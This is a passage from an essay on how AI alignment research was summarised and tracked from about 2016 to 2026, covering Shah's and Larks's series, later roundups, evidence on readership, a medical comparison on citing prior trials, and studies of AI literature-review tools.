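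One row of the 2022 overview is an early record of the agenda that became chain-of-thought monitoring. Larsen and Lifland listed "externalized reasoning oversight" as roughly one person's project for a summer, though others were working on the approach. Someone who read the annual reviews alone would not have known how small the agenda had been.

Larsen and Lifland expected mistakes and said they were relying on Cunningham's Law, the saying that the best way to get a right answer online is to post a wrong one. This worked at least twice. They rewrote the entry on the Center for AI Safety after an employee commented, and added to the entry on the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies how to avoid futures with a lot of suffering. But they included only a few academics, and wrote about groups instead of individual papers.

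Quintin Pope tried to fill that gap with a roundup of papers relevant to alignment, starting on 10 September 2022. Pope wanted to publish weekly and saw that writing summaries would make this difficult, so the roundups mostly reproduced each paper's abstract and added a short opinion. The first covered ten papers and got 122 points from readers' votes on LessWrong, while the highest score for any numbered issue of the Alignment Newsletter was 70. Voting on the site changed over those years, but the score suggests readers wanted something like this.

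Both the opinions and the comments were useful. Pope praised the ROME paper as far more than "poke random stuff and see that the output changes". A reader replied that people were making too much of the half of the paper about editing. The reader thought the edit probably wouldn't carry over to synonyms, and added that the researchers' own tracing had found each fact spread over several layers, so changing one layer might be the wrong approach. Pope agreed that the method wasn't directly very useful and valued it more as a check on the researchers' account of how the model stores facts. The reader also mentioned a forthcoming write-up by Thibodeau and colleagues, and a later comment linked to it. Someone deciding whether to use ROME would learn much more from this exchange than from the single link in the shallow review.

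Another commenter suggested a paper on DivDis, a way of training a model to learn several different rules that all fit its data, and explained that it was the technical basis for Stuart Armstrong's research at Aligned AI. Larsen and Lifland had illustrated the same research with a set of photographs in which every lion is in a desert and every husky is in snow. A model could learn to recognise the animals or the backgrounds, so Armstrong wanted it to learn both possibilities before anyone chose between them. Their entry doesn't mention DivDis, so a researcher needed both the survey and a comment under somebody else's list to connect the idea with the method.

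Pope wanted to introduce safety researchers to work they might not know, rather than record what was new, and several of the ten papers were a few years old. The second and third roundups each took nine days instead of seven. The fourth covered the kinds of solution neural networks tend to learn. Pope then stopped until 2023, when a grant and support from Cavendish Labs paid for a restart.

Rethink Priorities, the research consultancy that Larks had reviewed, supported a weekly summary of the top posts on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum. *EA & LW Forums Weekly Summary (5 − 11 Sep 22′)* (2022) covers the week in which Pope started. One edition describes an essay by Holden Karnofsky about what an imaginary AI company should do if it thinks transformative AI is between six months and two years away. Readers could get the outline of such an essay in a paragraph, but a paper that nobody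 had posted about had little chance of being included, because the editors chose from the forums' top posts.

After about eight months, the writer took a job managing AI governance research at Rethink Priorities, and the summaries went on hiatus. The organisation behind them expected to need four to six months to rethink them and hire someone. In the meantime it recommended other newsletters and a service that had an AI read forum posts aloud, but none of these summarised alignment papers. Belonging to an organisation hadn't protected the summaries from a change in their writer's work, as with the Center for AI Safety's newsletters.

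| Record | When | What readers got | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Newsletter | To January 2022, then July 2022 | Explanations and opinions | Only one issue with research after January |
| ML Safety Newsletter | Nine issues, December 2021 to September 2023 | Short summaries, some news | Mostly empirical machine learning |
| Larsen and Lifland | August 2022 | 24 groups, with opinions | Few academics |
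| Pope's roundups | Four in autumn 2022, restarted in 2023 | Abstracts and short opinions | Old and new papers mixed |
| Forum summaries | About eight months from late summer 2022 | Summaries of popular posts | Two forums only |

Together these covered much of the research from 2022. But a reader had to know of five sources, and nobody was comparing a whole year's output.

### What is left when a writer stops

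The back issues of the Alignment Newsletter and all six of Larks's reviews are still online. Because each issue is dated, they remain fairly reliable. A summary from 2019 still accurately describes a paper from 2019, even if later work has overturned the result. The spreadsheet of summaries also outlasted the newsletter, but it doesn't cover research published after Shah stopped adding to it.

The AI Safety Papers app, which combined Shah's summaries with Riedel and Deibel's bibliography, was easier to search. When it came out, Shah noticed that it didn't update automatically, so someone would have had to load each new batch of articles. Riedel and Deibel's collection also had hardly any new items to add. Shah pointed out that the app labelled every summary "Shah blurb", although other people had written some of them, and the developer agreed to change the label. Shah also wanted links to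 the original issues, which the developer thought were feasible but would require additions to the database.

Copies of the same issue can also differ. The Alignment Forum version of issue 173 correctly says that DeepMind found existing models "undertrained", meaning that they needed more data for their size. The episode notes reproduced by My Podcast Data say "overtrained" instead. Presumably someone corrected the web version after the notes had gone out. Readers could spot the mistake by checking the arithmetic further down the notes, which Shah had just told them they could skip.

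Some descriptions of the newsletter are also out of date. Multicore and Shah still call it weekly on LessWrong's page about newsletters, which nobody has updated since September 2020. In May 2026, Shah still said on his Effective Altruism Forum profile that he wrote summaries for it. A newcomer would have to check the date of the last issue to realise it had stopped.

The Longterm Wiki is more helpful in this respect, since it has a notice that it has not been actively maintained since May 2026. Wiki readers need such a warning more than newsletter readers do, because they expect a page to describe the present, and an unmaintained page gradually becomes less accurate without looking any different.

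### Did the field have "nearly no ratchet"?

In 2023, Leech complained that the field had "nearly no ratchet", meaning almost nothing to keep it from losing progress. The complaint was mainly that the field lacked common knowledge of who was doing what, how the projects were related, and which ones people had dropped or renamed.

When Leech wrote in late 2023, Larks's last review was nearly two years old, Shah's newsletter had not appeared for 16 months, and the forum summaries had paused earlier that year. In 2020, a researcher could have read Larks's review in winter and Shah's newsletter most weeks, and searched the spreadsheet in between. Leech's complaint therefore describes late 2023 better than it describes the whole period since 2016, although coverage had gaps even in the best years, as with infra-Bayesianism.

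The case that little was lost is strongest for published results. Researchers cite the papers they build on, so someone who reads about an improvement to CCS can find CCS. People can also list the papers retrospectively. The database in *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* reaches back before the lapse, and the 2026 count of conference papers includes 2022. Shah's newsletter had also become more selective, as he explained in the *Alignment Newsletter three year retrospective*, so a reader in 2022 lost an expert's selection more than an overview of the field.

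The reasons people changed direction are harder to recover later. A group that gives up on an idea seldom writes a paper about it, and a few years later its members may have moved on or remember the reasons differently. A reviewer who asks each group every year what it has dropped can record the answer while people still know it. Neither Shah nor Larks did this systematically, so their absence in 2022 removed only part of what Leech wanted. But Larks did look back at disappointing programmes, and Shah did return to old results, as with TruthfulQA.

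The claim thus looks exaggerated for results but fairly accurate for the state of projects. "Externalized reasoning oversight" kept its name from Larsen and Lifland's overview to Leech's, and anyone comparing the two could see that it had grown. But Leech called Redwood Research's harmlessness project "defunct" without saying why. He linked to a critique of that agenda, but a reader would have had to ask someone at Redwood whether the critique had anything to do with the decision.

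Leech didn't originally plan to provide the missing continuity either. He ended the introduction to the first shallow review with "See you in 5 years", but published the second 13 months later, after donors paid for it.

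## Did readers use them, and did they prevent repeated work?

The donors who paid for a second shallow review presumably expected people to use it, but we can't conclude from their donations that anyone did. Three claims about the summaries are easy to confuse: that people read them, that people acted on them, and that they kept researchers from repeating earlier work.

Reader counts and surveys can support the claim that people read the newsletters and reviews. To show that a reader acted on a summary, someone would have to identify a decision, such as a donation or a choice of project, and say what the reader would have done otherwise. It is harder to show that a summary prevented repeated work, because a researcher must have planned a project, learned from the summary that someone had already done it, and then dropped or changed the plan.

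Researchers seldom publish anything about plans they drop, so a summary could prevent a lot of repeated work and leave little evidence of it. An experiment could test for this effect. The organisers of a training programme could give half the participants a searchable database before they propose projects, and experts who don't know who had the database could count the proposals that repeat earlier work. Nobody seems to have tried this with any of the alignment summaries.

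### Who read them

The evidence is best for the Alignment Newsletter, because Shah kept asking about its readers. In 2019 he looked up 25 random subscribers, of whom he had met eight and heard of two more. The 25 included three students and two people involved with AI start-ups. He wrote in *Alignment Newsletter One Year Retrospective* that he found it very hard to work out why the people he didn't already know had subscribed.

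Apart from one colleague at CHAI, readers commented on the content of Shah's newsletter only about once every three or four weeks, although he also posted it on LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and Twitter. He thought readers might be using it as a list of interesting papers, which would give them little to comment on. But he thought it most likely that he was telling readers new things that they accepted at once, and he suspected that people don't learn much that way. One reader said it hardly seemed worth commenting on the web version because many people read the newsletter by email and would never see the comments. If that reader was right, the lack of comments is weak evidence about how carefully people read.

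Shah attached a survey to the 2019 retrospective but doesn't seem to have published the results. He did publish survey results in 2021. In their written answers, readers most often said that the newsletter helped them keep up with the field, especially with articles that weren't on the Alignment Forum. Shah had hoped for this benefit most, but in 2019 he thought it "entirely possible" that the newsletter didn't provide it at all. The answers are encouraging, but they came from the few readers who cared enough to fill in the survey. In *Alignment Newsletter three year retrospective*, written before the results came in, Shah was still as uncertain about the newsletter's impact as he had been two years earlier.

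In June and July 2022, the host of AXRP, a podcast about research on existential risk from AI, asked people how useful they had found 24 resources on alignment. Among the 30 respondents who were paid to do technical alignment research, those who had spent more than half an hour with the Alignment Newsletter rated it 3.2 on a scale from 0 to 4, higher than any other resource except AI Safety Camp.

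But few of them had spent that long with it. The host also published a "total usefulness" score for the top resources, calculated by multiplying the average rating by the number of users. The newsletter's total in this group was at most 19 and its average rating was 3.2, so it had at most about six users among the 30. A commenter who worked this out thought it was evidence that the newsletter wasn't achieving its main purpose of helping alignment researchers keep up.

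The real share was probably higher. Only 99 of the 139 people who described themselves in the survey left usable ratings, partly because pressing the "back" button could ruin someone's answers. By the same calculation, only nine of the 30 professionals had talked with alignment researchers at conferences, which seems too few. But the podcast had about eight users in this group, more than the newsletter, which is hard to reconcile with Shah's belief in 2019 that nearly everyone in the field read his work.

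The ML Safety Newsletter tied with Shah's when the professionals said which resources they would recommend to colleagues. Larks's reviews were also among the 24 resources but didn't appear in any of the published top rankings.

### What readers did with them

Some readers described how they used the summaries. In 2019 one told Shah that without the newsletter they wouldn't know how to find all the relevant new papers. A second-year college student looked up whatever they didn't understand in the newsletter to build up their knowledge of the subject. Xiaohu Zhu translated issues into Mandarin. The reader who told Larks they would miss his reviews had used them to catch up and to teach beginners.

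These comments are decent evidence that people learned from the summaries, but no commenter mentions a research project or a donation that would have been different without them.

Larks found it just as difficult to tell what donors had done. He later wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that the reviews had become "a huge amount of somewhat painful work" and that it was never clear how many people they helped. The reviews got a lot of votes on the forum, he said, but so did posts that took far less effort, and he had few other ways to judge. On his list of posts, for example, the 2021 review has 176 points and 18 comments, while a one-minute link post about OpenAI's dismissal of Sam Altman has 133 points and 89 comments.

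Someone in the discussion asked Larks whether any donors had told him they had benefited from a review or made a specific decision because of one. He said some had, sometimes years later, but usually without saying how much difference it had made. The highlight for him was probably a mention by Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind. Larks heard about it only long afterwards and didn't know of anything Suleyman had done as a result.

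If some donors waited years to tell Larks that he had influenced them, others probably never did, so he probably underestimated his influence. After the reviews stopped, one participant still saw a need for them and was willing to consider paying him for past reviews or commissioning new ones for 2022 and 2023.

The clearest evidence of use is that Riedel and Deibel, as well as Kirchner and colleagues, drew on both series when compiling their own collections. The summaries therefore helped preserve a list of the field's work, but it is less clear that researchers consulted the list before starting something new.

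### Looking for repeated work

Shah's use of his spreadsheet is the best-documented case of a researcher using summaries to get back to earlier work, but he didn't describe changing a project because of what he found there. In 2019, another reader planned to go back through old issues if they took up the subject seriously in a few years. Had the reader followed through, that would have been a good example of using the newsletter as a record of the field's earlier work.

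There seems to be no published account of a researcher dropping or redirecting a project because one of these summaries showed that someone had already done it, and no documented case of someone repeating work that a summary had recorded. Repeated work should be easier to find than dropped or redirected projects, because both the original and the repetition may be public. Someone could look for later papers that ask the same questions as those in Shah's spreadsheet and check whether they cite the earlier ones. Nobody appears to have done this.

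Some researchers say they repeat thinking that others have already done. In March 2022 a group that wanted to build AI tools for alignment research surveyed people about how they worked, and got 22 responses. *Results from a survey on tool use and workflows in alignment* quotes one respondent who wanted help finding out whether someone else had already had the same idea "with different names for everything", and who expected this to save a lot of time thinking about things that other people had already figured out.

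By then the Alignment Newsletter had existed for almost four years and Larks had published all six reviews. Neither series was well suited to this respondent's problem, because people can't search for an idea under a name they don't know. Another respondent wanted curated, searchable information. A third skipped most of what appeared on the Alignment Forum, because they thought it missed the core of the problem, and concentrated on a few people they knew. A better digest would probably have helped the second respondent but not the third.

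Some repetition is also useful, because other researchers have more reason to believe a result that two teams reached independently. A count of repeated projects would therefore overstate the waste unless it excluded those needed to check a result.

### A comparison from medicine

Medical researchers have had large, professionally maintained indexes of their literature for decades, so medicine shows what can happen when a field has a good record. *A systematic examination of the citation of prior research* (Robinson and Goodman, 2011) measured how often reports of randomised trials cited earlier trials of the same treatment.

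They started from meta-analyses, which are studies that pool the results of several trials on one question. They found 227 from 2004 that each combined at least four trials. These contained 1,523 trials, published between 1963 and 2004. Each meta-analysis gave them a list of trials that a later trial on the same question could have cited. They counted only trials that had come out more than a year before the later one, and calculated for each report

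prior research citation index = (earlier trials cited) / (earlier trials available to cite)

A report that cited three of ten available earlier trials had an index of 0.3. The median index was 0.21, so a typical report left out nearly four-fifths of the relevant trials. The cited trials typically contained only 24% of the earlier participants, so researchers weren't citing mainly the large trials. Of the 1,101 reports with at least five earlier trials to cite, 254 cited none and 257 cited only one. The median number of citations was two, and it didn't rise as more trials became available.

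Meta-analysts had found the earlier trials, so most of the problem was probably not missing records. Researchers running later trials either hadn't looked for the earlier ones or had left them out of their reports. Robinson and Goodman couldn't tell which, and acknowledged that some teams may have considered uncited trials when designing their own. A missing citation also doesn't prove that a trial was unnecessary, because doctors often need more than one trial to trust a result.

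Even so, the figures are a reason not to assume that researchers will use a record just because it exists. Alignment researchers had the advantage of a field small enough in its early years for many of them to hear about one another's work in conversation. But medical researchers had a stronger reason to check for earlier work, since an unnecessary trial can put patients at risk.

Medical researchers have since become more likely to cite reviews of earlier work. *Trends of Randomized Clinical Trials Citing Prior Systematic Reviews, 2007-2021* covers 4,003 trial reports. The share that cited a systematic review, which tries to collect all the evidence on a question, rose from 35.5% in 2007–2008 to 71.8% from 2020 onwards. These percentages aren't comparable with Robinson and Goodman's, because citing one review is easier than citing every earlier trial.

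### Can an AI assistant replace the summaries?

A researcher who wouldn't open a spreadsheet might still ask an AI assistant a question. To replace Shah or Larks, the assistant would need to find most of the relevant work, select what matters, and judge how good it is.

In *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues (2026) tested all of these abilities on the "Spanish plume", a weather pattern that can bring severe storms to western Europe. Schultz had already reviewed the literature on it by hand and found 102 articles that used the phrase. Of these, 18 discussed it substantially and 84 mentioned it in passing.

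The table shows results for Codex and Claude Code, two agents that run on the user's computer, and for NotebookLM, which answers from documents the user uploads. Two experts rated the tools' reviews without knowing which tool had written each one.

| | Codex | Claude Code | NotebookLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall: articles found without a library login (of 102) | 42 | 15 | Not scored |
| Recall: articles found with a library login (of 102) | 82 | 79 | Not tested |
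| Selection: passing mentions wrongly classed as substantial (of 84) | 66 | 34 | 65 |
| Judgement: insight, rated by the original review's lead author (1–5) | 3.2 | 4.2 | 3.4 |
| Judgement: insight, rated by an outside expert (1–5) | 2.4 | 2.5 | 2.3 |

The library login greatly improved recall, because publishers had been blocking the tools from much of the literature. Most alignment research is free to read online, so blocking should be less of a problem there. But the tools were searching for an exact phrase, which is easier than finding an idea whose name has changed.

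To test selection, the researchers gave each tool all 102 articles. All three tools identified the 18 substantial ones, but they also marked many others as important. Each list had between 52 and 84 articles, most of which Shah's readers could have skipped.

Both experts found the written reviews largely accurate. They disagreed about how insightful the reviews were, and the outside expert called the results "fine, but quite uninsightful". One tool wrote of an "absolute consensus", although it had been told to describe something as a consensus only if the sources demonstrated one. One also repeated a mistaken description of the plume that appears in several of the articles, the kind of mistake a critical reviewer is supposed to catch. Al Kalbani and colleagues thought the lack of insight was partly due to their instructions, which penalised unsupported statements without rewarding good interpretation.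 They had also used each company's cheapest paid plan.

Other researchers have got better results from systems built for the purpose. In *Rethinking Literature Search Evaluation*, Sahu, Charlin and Pal (2026) tested a system on 250 computer science papers. It reads a paper, writes search queries, and follows the references in whatever it finds. It found more than 80% of the works the papers cited, compared with less than 20% for an ordinary keyword search. Following references could also lead a researcher to an idea under its old name, if later papers cite the earlier ones.

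The test mainly measured recall, and the system needed a list of about 10,000 candidates to find 80% of the cited works. The first 100 results from its best version contained 22% of them. The system also started from the full text of a finished paper. A search could prevent repeated work while a researcher is still deciding whether to begin a project, but at that stage the researcher has much less to give the system.

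Sahu and colleagues also questioned whether authors' own citations were the right target. A language model they used as a judge rated only 51% of those citations as at least moderately relevant to the citing paper, compared with 86–88% of the works on the best automated lists of the same length. The authors' citations were also about 2.5 times as likely as works on those lists to be by the authors themselves or a direct collaborator. The model was given only the titles and abstracts of the cited works, and authors have good reasons to cite software or standard methods that aren't closely related to their topic. But the result suggests that researchers who rely on people they know could miss relevant work by strangers.

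*DeepSurvey* (2026) describes a system that writes whole surveys, and reports that experts preferred them to human-written ones 83.3% of the time for overall quality and every time for depth. The outside expert's low scores in the Spanish plume test therefore don't show that AI systems in general can't write a good review.

*DeepSurvey* also gave an AI coding agent a single survey as its only source of literature and measured how well it then performed. The agent did better with a survey by DeepSurvey than with any other, including the human-written ones. Nobody has run a similar experiment on readers of the alignment summaries, and this one measured the agent's performance, not whether it repeated earlier work.

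Invented references have become less of a problem too. In a February 2026 study, GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, invented citations 78–90% of the time, while the OpenScholar system was about as accurate as human experts, according to Nature Asia's *コンピューターサイエンス:人工知能を活用した科学文献のレビューの改善* (2026). Every article the tools named in the scored parts of the Spanish plume test was real, but two of the search reports gave real articles the wrong titles, much like the invented titles in the 2025 shallow review.

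Human summaries are harder for an assistant to replace when the writer knew something that wasn't in the papers. Shah learned such things by talking to authors, and Larks learned them from organisations that confided in him. An assistant can use this information only if someone writes it down.

An assistant could help most with the problem that Robinson and Goodman found in medicine. A research group could have one automatically check every new proposal against earlier work, so nobody would have to remember to search. It would still miss projects that researchers abandoned without telling anyone.
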